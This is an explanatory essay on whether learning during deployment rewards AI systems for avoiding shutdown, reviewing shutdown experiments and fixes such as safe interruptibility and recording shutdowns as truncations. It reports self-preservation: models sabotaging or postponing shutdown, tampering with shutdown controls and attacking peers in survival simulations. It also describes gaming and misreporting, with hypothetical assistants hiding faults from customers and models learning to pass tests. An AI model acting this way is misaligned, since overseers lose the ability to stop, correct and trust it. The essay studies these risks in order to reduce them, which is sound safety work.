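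No published experiment appears to have made this comparison, either in simple agents or in language models. The nearest evidence comes from small agents that learned to postpone the end of a closed episode, and from tests of how language models that are no longer being trained respond to shutdown.

### A button that buys four more steps

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) trained simple agents to collect coins in a small grid. A run ends after four steps unless the agent steps on a button, which adds four more. The best coin an agent can collect is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long run. The researchers mainly wanted to train agents to be neutral about how long they run, but they also trained ten comparison agents whose only reward was the value of each coin they collected.

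After 131,072 runs, the comparison agents almost always pressed the button and then collected the coin worth 3. They averaged 0.199 on a measure that is 0 for an agent that always picks the same run length and 1 for an agent that picks each length half the time. An agent that chose the longer run about 97% of the time would get this score.

The discount factor γ was 0.95, so each step of delay reduced a coin's value by only 5%. The coin worth 2, collected on the fourth step, contributes 2 × 0.95³, or about 1.71, to the return. The coin worth 3, collected on the eighth step, contributes 3 × 0.95⁷, or about 2.10. The coins alone therefore favour pressing the button, with no reward for the press itself or for lasting longer. If the agent could reach the coin worth 3 within the first four steps, the same reward rule would give it no reason to press.

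Like the agent in *AI Safety Gridworlds* that learned to disable its off switch, these agents learned everything in closed episodes. The learning rule counted reward from the extra four steps, and no run affected the reward in another. The experiment confirms that training strengthens behaviour that postpones an ending if the added time leads to more reward. It did not include agents that could press the same button but got credit only for coins from the first four steps. The formulas predict that those agents would take the coin worth 2. It is much harder to predict whether agents trained with credit for later steps would also avoid other kinds of shutdown.

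Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the work to neural networks in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, training them on 976 grids and testing them on 200 unfamiliar ones. They also turned the grids into written questions for language models, such as whether to collect a coin worth 2 or press a button and collect one worth 4. A forum post on the same work, *Towards shutdownable agents*, describes a further test in which the language models could accept a loss to influence when shutdown occurred. Without training for neutrality, a Qwen model chose to do so with an average probability of 0.62 and a Llama model with 0.42. These figures don't isolate the effect of reward in the coin task, because both models had already learned from huge amounts of text.

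### Language models that are told to stop

The best-known shutdown tests on language models come from Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour. A model works through a series of maths problems on a computer and learns partway through that asking for the next problem will shut the computer down. Palisade reported that OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even after being told to allow the shutdown. Other models sabotaged it less often.

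Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* re-examined the result in a similar environment, first with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It counted a model as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem. Trying to save its work first counted as non-compliance, so the measure is stricter than Palisade's, which counted only successful sabotage. Each figure comes from 1,000 runs.

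| What the model was told | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Finish the problems; a shutdown notice then arrives partway through | 7% |
| The same, with advance warning to comply with any shutdown | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after a wipe | 100% |
| Finish the problems; the shutdown request arrives only afterwards | 100% |

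With the clearer instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also each complied in all 500 runs. When Gemini did resist after a warning, its reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or at least keeping its progress. Google DeepMind concluded that the models were unsure which of two instructions took priority, and that the environment was too sensitive to wording to reveal a drive to survive.

Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, which reduced the resistance but didn't eliminate it. Google DeepMind tested Palisade's wording in its own environment and found it less effective than the instructions Google DeepMind had written. Even zero failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and Google DeepMind doesn't claim that its instructions would work elsewhere.

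A commenter on the post objected that the models had still worked out that a shutdown would interfere with their task. The commenter argued that clear instructions outweighed this reasoning without removing it, and that more training on long tasks will strengthen it. Someone who appears to be one of the researchers replied that all the results can be explained by models resisting a particular shutdown because it would interrupt an assigned task, though the results don't rule out that the models have learned to preserve themselves whenever they have the choice.

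The comparison with a shutdown request made after the task favours the narrow reading, because a model with a general wish to continue would have had the same reason to resist once the problems were done. But the commenter's prediction is about future training, so tests of already trained models can't settle it. Both sides also agree that an unfinished task can by itself give a model a reason to avoid shutdown, which is the point that matters most here.

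### Larger tests in 2026

The maths environment is a single artificial scene, and a model in it can't tell whether a shutdown message is genuine. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) addressed both problems in *ShutdownMod*. They inserted a shutdown request at a chosen point in recorded sessions of agents at work and tested how a model responded. The model could ask for a check of the request's digital signature before deciding. Seven models faced six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 sessions, 63,000 tests in total.

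The sessions came from three sources. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and 1.4% on SWE-chat (developers' actual conversations with coding agents). The open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench 2, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three.

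Without the signature check, Fable 5's rate on Terminal-Bench 2 was 23.0% instead of 0%, and Qwen's was 47.5%. Some of the refusals were probably sensible caution. When Biyani and colleagues hid fake shutdown requests in files that the agents read, Fable 5 obeyed one of 32 and Qwen obeyed none. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely ignored genuine requests, obeyed 26. A test that counts every refusal as resistance would therefore give a model a worse score for rejecting fake requests.

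Doubt about the sender doesn't explain every case. On SWE-chat, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the check had confirmed the request. In about a quarter of the non-compliant responses there, the model put the task first. In one SWE-bench test, the model Kimi K3 postponed a confirmed shutdown because it had finished a repair but not yet submitted it. This resembles the persistence that training could produce by scoring interrupted runs as failures. If that were the main cause, though, models should resist more as they get closer to finishing the task. The non-compliance rate rose on SWE-bench, from 0.3% early in a session to 1.2% late, but it stayed level on SWE-chat, and on Terminal-Bench 2 it peaked in the middle and then fell. Over half of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench gave no reason.

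These tests would also miss the main behaviour at issue in the argument about survival. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would count as fully compliant. So would the assistant that learned from quarterly profit to hide its faults.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested what agents do before a shutdown. In one of its seven tasks, an agent must submit its analyses before the machine it is using goes out of service. It can request an extension or tamper with the shutdown controls. The other tasks also offer an official route and a forbidden shortcut, such as keeping hidden notes for future sessions or taking credits from another team's budget.

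Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that ten models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of those cases. Blocking the official route raised the number from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. Raising the stakes to critical did not change the rate, and adding existential language to the critical stakes lowered it by half a percentage point. When the shortcut was allowed but no longer helped with the task, models used it 7.6 percentage points less often than when it was allowed and useful. The agents had usually tried the official route first. These results fit a drive to complete the task better than a drive to survive. But the agents had little future to protect, because the runs were short and no memory carried over between them.

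### When the wording supplies the motive

Rates are much higher in some other tests, but those tests often make the model's own replacement the central issue. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests how models judge replacement decisions. A model that applied one consistent standard would show a bias of 0%. Most of the instruction-following models were well above that, some at 40–50%, while a Sonnet model from Anthropic scored 3.5%. The bias was strongest when the proposed replacement was only slightly better, which left the models the most room to argue.

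In a smaller experiment, described in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang had four models make decisions about shutdown, with or without another model in the context. The presence of this peer raised GPT-4o's rate of self-preservation from 1% to 43%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 2% to 83%. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the difference came entirely from the context.

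*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, examines two earlier studies of self-preservation. One placed 16 models in acute crises where only a harmful action could preserve their goal. The review concludes that such scenarios can't yet distinguish self-preservation as a means to a goal from simpler responses that the scenario triggers. It adds that neither study looked for slower strategies, such as concealing abilities or acting early to prevent a shutdown.

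### Agents that must eat to keep running

In survival simulations, whether an agent keeps operating depends directly on what it does. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed language-model agents on a 30 × 30 grid with scattered energy sources. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying put uses 1, and an agent dies when its energy reaches zero. Agents can also share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The agents' instructions describe the world and the available actions but do not mention survival as a goal.

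In one experiment, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and none available anywhere else. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and two Gemini 2.5 models in 50%. Neither Claude model attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. When the instructions called the situation a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%. The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six trials per condition, so GPT-4o's attacks may have fallen only from five to one.

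In another experiment, Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch a treasure. GPT-4o always complied when the path was safe, but only a third of the time when it led through lethal poison. They interpreted this as a preference for survival over the task. But the models that always entered the poison advanced only 6.7 steps on average, about half as far as on the safe path, presumably because the poison killed them. Since entering the poison didn't get them the treasure either, refusing may not have made the agents any less successful at the task.

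These simulations contain the environmental half of the link but not the training half. An agent that gathered energy acted for longer, but dying did not lower any score and surviving longer did not change any weights. Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to survival-oriented habits that the models absorbed from human text. The effect of the word "game" on GPT-4o suggests that the models were also responding to how the scenario was framed.

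### Where a frozen model's behaviour comes from

None of these language-model tests updated the weights in response to a shutdown, and every run started from the same weights. Whatever led the models to avoid shutdown was already in their weights or in the text they were reading, so learning in deployment cannot be the cause.

Several possible examples come from training before release. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a model trained on example answers that treated the model's continued operation as worth preserving. When shutdown or replacement came up in later conversations, the model argued for being kept on, citing the context it had built up and its unfinished work. Each training example was a single question and answer, with no reward or actual shutdown. Training on ordinary text about machines that object to being switched off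 could have a similar but weaker effect.

Reward before release may matter too. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues, who found that models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more training on human feedback. Among the language-model results, this comes closest to the comparison needed to test the link, because it relates the amount of training to the attitude towards shutdown. But such training usually scores single replies, and a shutdown months later could not have changed those scores. The models may have learned to give answers that people found appealing, and a preference stated in a questionnaire may not predict what an agent would do.

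These rates can serve as a baseline. To test for an effect of continual learning, a company could run the same shutdown tests on a model at release and again after months of updates. It would also need to test a frozen copy with the same notes and instructions as the updated model, since removing the signature check alone raised one model's resistance rate from 0% to 23%. If the frozen copy resisted 1.4% of requests, as the models did on average on SWE-chat, the company would need about 1,600 independent tests of each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. It would also have to update several copies separately, because in Krueger and colleagues' experiments the same learning rule led some agents to cooperate and others to defect.

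## Can a system keep learning without being rewarded for staying on?

A company could cut the link between survival and reward by freezing its model at release, but it would lose the benefits of learning during deployment that Behdin and colleagues describe. It could instead keep updating the model and change what the updates count. The argument needs all four of its premises, so removing any one of them would break it. Most available methods target premise 3, that the training updates are sensitive to the reward lost in a shutdown.

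### Interruptions that do not affect learning

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it indoors. These shutdowns make the reward for working outside lower than the designers intended, so the robot has an incentive to stay inside and sort boxes.

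Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour rather than an event in its surroundings. During an interruption, a fixed rule such as "stand still" chooses the agent's actions. An agent is safely interruptible if the chance that a button press takes effect rises to 1 over time and the agent's own policy still approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. The agent still loses reward during an interruption, so premises 1 and 2 remain true, but the loss no longer affects what it learns.

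Whether an algorithm qualifies depends on one term in its update. Sarsa, another standard algorithm, estimates the return Q from each action in each state, as Q-learning does. Both move the estimate towards the reward r that has just arrived plus a discounted value for what comes next:

- Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q among the actions available next)
- Sarsa: r + γ × (the Q of the action the agent actually takes next)

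If an interruption makes the agent stand still, Sarsa uses the low value of standing still to update its estimate of the previous step. Q-learning instead uses the value of the best available action, whether or not the interruption let the agent take it.

Orseau and Armstrong use a small example with a discount factor γ of 0.5 to prove that Sarsa is not safely interruptible. An agent can earn 0.9 at every step in a place where it is never interrupted, for a return of 1.8. It can also earn 1 at every step on a route through a place where it may be interrupted, for a return of 2 if no interruption occurs. If an interruption reduces the reward there to 0 at least half the time, the route is worth at most 1.75, so Sarsa learns to avoid the place where people can stop it. Q-learning still assigns the route a value of 2. Sarsa also becomes safely interruptible if its update uses an action drawn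 from the agent's own policy instead of the imposed one.

The proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every state forever, so the button cannot always work. In one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient, a press at step t takes effect with probability 1 − c/log t, where c is at most 1. If c is 1, about 7% of presses would fail after a million steps and about 5% after a billion. In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) object that engineers would have to find a workable schedule by experiment. Orseau and Armstrong's slow schedule covers the worst case, in which an operator tries to interrupt at every step, so a real system could probably use a faster one.

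Orseau and Armstrong left open whether the result extends to methods that adjust a policy directly, such as the policy-gradient rules that companies use for language models. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this depends on the objective an algorithm satisfies in the long run. Their finding corrects Leike and colleagues, who had attributed the difference in their off-switch experiment to whether learning was on-policy or off-policy. The modified Sarsa is on-policy, yet it ignores interruptions.

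Langlois and Everitt also tested evolution strategies, which try variations of a policy and favour those that earn the most reward. Like ordinary Sarsa, these learned to disable the off switch, because they respond only to total reward and disabling the switch raises it. Langlois and Everitt did not test a policy-gradient rule, but such a rule scores an action by the reward that actually followed, including any loss from an interruption, so without a correction it should also favour disabling the switch. A2C, which uses a policy gradient, learned to press the button in the experiment by Leike and colleagues.

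An algorithm that ignores every change to its actions, including interruptions, can't learn to avoid damaging itself. In another grid world, an agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves become random and it struggles to reach its goal. Q-learning and the modified Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. Designers can get an agent to avoid the whisky and leave the switch alone by recording the whisky's effect as part of the environment and the supervisor's interruption as a change to the agent, but they then have to sort the two kinds of event themselves.

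With several agents, one agent can learn from another's interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. But he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is close behind, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely, which leaves Adam able to brake but unwilling to.

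El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore require that, given what all the agents did, the frequency of interruptions has no effect on any agent's update. Q-learning can meet this condition if every agent sees every other agent's actions. Agents that see only their own actions can fail even in very simple games, because they learn from the behaviour that interruptions impose on the others. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that these agents can also meet the condition if they detect interruptions and remove the affected steps from their data. Copies of CodeBot that work on one program without seeing each other's actions would need this kind of filter.

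Removing data is risky in other settings. Orseau and Armstrong warn that discarding interrupted histories can itself introduce a bias, and dropping the retired copies of CodeBot from an update could reverse the update's direction. The proof by El Mhamdi and colleagues and Orseau and Armstrong's results for Q-learning and Sarsa all assume that agents can get from any state to any other in finite time.

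A permanent shutdown breaks this assumption. After an interruption, the warehouse robot returns to work and gathers new data about carrying boxes, but after a permanent shutdown it gathers none. Q-learning also needs a next state with actions to choose from. If engineers record the shutdown as a termination, there is no such state, so the value after shutdown is 0. A safely interruptible Q-learning agent can therefore still learn to avoid a permanent shutdown.

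### Recording a shutdown as a truncation

Engineers can make the learning rule ignore permanent shutdowns too by recording them as truncations. Suppose an action earns r and is followed by a shutdown with probability p, and that the value of carrying on from there is V. The average credit for the action is:

- with shutdowns as terminations: r + (1 − p)γV
- with shutdowns as truncations: (1 − p)(r + γV) + p(r + γV) = r + γV

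With truncations, p drops out, and the credit is the same as if the system had never stopped. If two actions differ only in how likely they make a shutdown, they get equal credit, so the updates favor neither. Pardo and colleagues developed this treatment for time limits, but they say it is valid for any early ending that the task itself does not cause.

For the assistant that learns every night from quarterly profit, telling a customer about a fault saves 1 unit in repairs but raises the chance of cancellation by 8 percentage points. With 60 working days left, a cancellation removes 60 units of profit. If the company records it as a truncation, it adds back an estimate of that lost profit, and the result depends on the estimate:

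| Estimated profit added back after a cancellation | Credit for telling the customer, minus credit for hiding the fault |
|---|---|
| 0 (a termination) | −3.8 |
| 40 | −0.6 |
| 60 (accurate) | +1.0 |
| 80 | +2.6 |

With an accurate estimate, only the saving on repairs remains, so the update favours telling the customer about the fault. Telling the customer still earns more credit if the estimate is up to 12.5 units too low. If the estimate is too high, the assistant gains from being cancelled. With an estimate of 80 units, each extra percentage point of cancellation risk earns 0.2 units of credit, so the update would favour provoking cancellations even when there is no fault to report.

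Pardo and colleagues note that their method needs reliable predictions, which in turn need enough exploration. The company never sees what a customer who cancelled would have gone on to pay, and customers who stayed after a similar complaint may have been more patient. If the company itself decides whether to shut a copy down, it could occasionally let the copy run on and record what follows. Orseau and Armstrong's proofs similarly require their button to fail now and then, so that the agent keeps learning what would have happened.

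The truncation rule is one of a wider family of methods that let an event change an agent's reward without giving the agent a reason to influence the event. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe these methods in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*. Their example of the problem is a robot whose job is to give wristbands to adults at a concert and later serve drinks to people wearing them. It earns 1 point for each drink served to someone with a wristband and loses 1 point for each mistake found in a spot check of 1% of guests. The robot gives everybody a wristband, because that earns 0.99 points per guest, compared with about 0.5 for giving them only to guests who look old enough.

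One of their remedies is a single corrective payment when the agent switches from an old reward to a new one:

C = V*(old reward) − V(new reward)

V* is the most the agent could still have expected under the old reward, and V is what it will now get under the new one. The new rewards and the compensating reward add up to V*, so before the switch the agent has no reason to hasten, delay or prepare for it. In the concert example, the compensating reward cancels what the robot would gain later from the extra wristbands.

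If shutdown is treated as a switch to a reward of zero forever, the value after the switch is 0, so the compensating reward equals the value of continuing. Recording a shutdown as a truncation adds an estimate of roughly the same amount. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent knows the true model of its world, but a learning system does not.

Riedl and Harrison describe why it is hard to compensate an agent correctly for being interrupted. Too little compensation does not change the agent's decision, too much may make interruption attractive, and the compensation has to be given in the right states. They propose removing the loss of reward instead, which targets premise 1. When someone presses the button, the agent's sensors and controls switch to a simulation in which it keeps earning reward, while the operator steers the real machine to safety. A copy of the agent with learning frozen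 then takes the machine back to its work before the learning agent returns to the real world.

The simulation has to be as hard as reality, because an easier one would teach the agent to seek interruptions. Riedl and Harrison tested the basic idea only in simple grid worlds. For a permanent shutdown, somebody would have to keep the simulation running indefinitely, and letting the learning rule add an estimate of the same reward would be simpler.

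A system that is indifferent to shutdown has no incentive to keep its off switch working. Suppose CodeBot can tidy a server in two ways, and the slightly faster one deletes a file that the company's shutdown command needs. If shutdowns are recorded as truncations, disabling that command does not reduce CodeBot's reward, so a gain of 0.01 from the faster way is enough for the updates to favour it. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge a related weakness in their method, that an agent that deleted the corrective reward would neither gain nor lose expected reward. They suggest a small adjustment to make the corrective reward more stable, and hope that later research will produce agents that actively help people to correct them.

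An indifferent system also has no reason to prepare for its own replacement. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of an agent that is interrupted every night at 2 a.m., and that people would want to leave its work in good order first. They suspect this needs a completely different solution. A company could score handover notes separately, but it would have to make sure the score doesn't also reward postponing the handover.

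### Short credit spans and sealed episodes

Treating a shutdown as a truncation keeps the distant future in the score but makes that part of the score independent of the shutdown. A company can also leave the distant future out by shortening the period over which later rewards are credited to an action, until a shutdown rarely falls within it.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) formally describes a system called BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. No information can leave the room while the door is closed, and opening the door ends the episode. BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise reward in the current episode only. By the time anything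 it has said can affect the outside world, the operator has already given the episode's last reward, so gaining power outside cannot raise that episode's total.

BoMAI updates its beliefs about the world with every observation and reward, through an endless series of episodes. It therefore shows that, at least in theory, a system can keep learning without a link between its survival and its reward. BoMAI lets a human mentor control some whole episodes, under much the same rule as Mentee, and the probability that it does so falls to zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor, if the set of possible worlds it considers includes the true one.

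That condition makes BoMAI impossible to build, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. Cohen and colleagues offer it as a precise object to analyse and hope that its design will inform practical systems. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later paper on BoMAI, points out that the agent has to learn that acting on the outside world is useless, and an agent with a mistaken model could still try to do so. Its predictions about the effects of its actions become accurate only in the long run, so the safety result also concerns the long run.

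Sealing the box does not remove the link between staying on and reward within an episode. According to the 2021 paper, any power BoMAI seeks would be limited to the box, but the operator is in the box too. If BoMAI loses the remaining rewards when the operator leaves early, it has a reason to keep the operator in the room, for example by making the conversation more interesting than useful.

A deployed coding assistant is also far from sealed, because its edits reach the customer's program while the episode is still running and the customer can cancel before the score arrives. Only the limit on which rewards are credited to an action carries over from the sealed setup. Context swapping, another way to enforce such a limit, failed in the simulated news recommender.

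A system trained on reward over a short span doesn't become competent at tasks whose rewards come late. Suppose an assistant earns a reward of 1 a day, and it can spend three days reorganising a customer's code, earning nothing, and then earn 1.5 a day. Over a span of K days, reorganising earns 1.5 × (K − 3) and carrying on as before earns K, so the updates favour reorganising only when K is more than 9.

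A longer span gradually restores the link between survival and reward, since removing a 1% daily risk of shutdown is worth 0.4 over 10 days and 36.6 over 100. A 10-day span is enough for the assistant to learn to reorganise code, and it leaves little reward to gain from avoiding shutdown. A company that chooses the shortest span that teaches the skills it needs would get most of the benefit at a small fraction of the risk. The risk would be larger if the assistant could foresee a shutdown within the 10 days.

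Having people score plans on their likely long-term results could recover some of the lost competence, but it could also reward plans that include keeping the assistant in service. Choosing among versions of the assistant could still favour whatever keeps customers for a quarter.

### Limiting what an update can change

The methods so far change how much a shutdown counts in an update. A company can also limit how far any update changes the system, which weakens premise 4 (updates strengthen behaviour that keeps the system on). The incentive remains, but its effect is smaller and easier to find and undo.

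In 2026, researchers studying continual learning in language models recommended storing as much as possible of what the models learn in text that people can read, edit and delete. Ideally, a system would have to use an explicit command to save each new memory and reason in plain language whenever it used a memory. If CodeBot saved an instruction to hide faults, a reviewer could find and remove it. The researchers think an early choice of text could last, because companies would build tools around readable memories and use them to find errors.

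Biddulph and Carroll developed one such method, prompt optimisation. A second model reads a batch of the system's answers with their rewards and rewrites the system's instructions to earn more, while the weights stay fixed. They acknowledge that one set of instructions may not hold everything a system needs to learn, and that the method does not perform as well as reinforcement learning on the weights. A company could reserve it for the changes that matter most for safety. People can read the instructions, but if cancellations lower the reward, the second model will still search for instructions that prevent them, and only a reviewer who knows what to look for will stop the worst ones.

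If the weights do change, the company can limit how far the updated model departs from the one it tested. One suggestion is to track the divergence between the two models as the updated one writes, and to switch to the original once the total passes a threshold. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes drift bounds, which would require a new evaluation whenever a deployed model drifts too far from the version that was evaluated.

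The effect of such a limit depends heavily on how the company calculates it. Suppose the limit is 0.02 (in natural-logarithm units) on KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and the released model hides a fault in 2% of the conversations where it finds one. If the limit applies to each of these conversations, updates can raise that rate to about 5% at most. But if it applies to the average over all conversations, and only one in a hundred involves a fault, the whole allowance could go to those, and updates could raise the rate to about 67%.

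### Testing a system that keeps changing

A drift bound helps only if somebody knows what the original model was like and checks whether the new one is still like it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that a test result for a continual learner loses validity as the learner changes. CodeBot might pass every test at release and then learn from users who object to its refusals. Many of these users have legitimate reasons, so the updates gradually teach it to refuse less. Nothing protects its safety training from these updates, because the same weights hold its safety habits and its skills.

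The Initiative suggests logging what the model learns, keeping the parts that encode safe behaviour separate from the parts that learn, and replacing one-off approval with continuous monitoring. It also hopes researchers will learn to check directly whether the internal mechanisms behind a refusal are still intact after an update. It does not describe any of these measures as fully developed.

If conversations from repeated tests enter the training data, the model may learn to pass tests instead of to be safe. The problem is worse if the company withdraws a model that fails and the credit span extends past the withdrawal. The updates then favour passing for the same reason that they favoured hiding faults from customers.

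Langlois and Everitt built a small example in which a supervisor runs the agent's policy in a simulation and, if the simulated agent exploits a flaw in the scoring, aborts the real task with a 3-point penalty. Completing the real task honestly earns 2 points, and exploiting the flaw earns 3. In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies learned to complete the simulated task honestly and exploit the flaw in the real one. Q-learning and a modified version of Sarsa exploited the flaw in both, so the supervisor kept catching them. They earned less, but Langlois and Everitt consider them arguably preferable because their behaviour shows the supervisor that the reward is flawed.

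A learning rule that ignores oversight therefore also helps keep the tests informative. For CodeBot, this would mean keeping test conversations out of the training data and recording any withdrawal that follows a failed test as a truncation. But the company cannot keep out ordinary conversations that resemble tests, and a model could still learn from them to behave more carefully when a conversation looks like a test.

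If a test reveals a problem, the company can restore an earlier version of the weights, but only if it has kept that version and notices the problem in time. Restoring the weights doesn't reverse what the model has already done, such as writing notes that later versions will read. A rollback also needs the same treatment as a shutdown, because it takes the newer version out of service. If the score counts this as a loss, the updates will favour behaviour that avoids it.

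A company can also repeat character training, which teaches a model stable values and habits, alongside the updates from live work. It could add examples to each nightly update in which CodeBot reports its own faults and accepts being withdrawn. If the live reward favours hiding faults, however, the two kinds of training will push the model in opposite directions every night, and the model could learn to behave well only in situations like the added examples. Character training is more likely to work once the company has shortened the credit span or corrected the score, because it then only has to counter accidental drift. Thornley and colleagues take a related approach, training agents to be neutral about how long they run. This changes the agent's preferences but not the reward that a shutdown removes.
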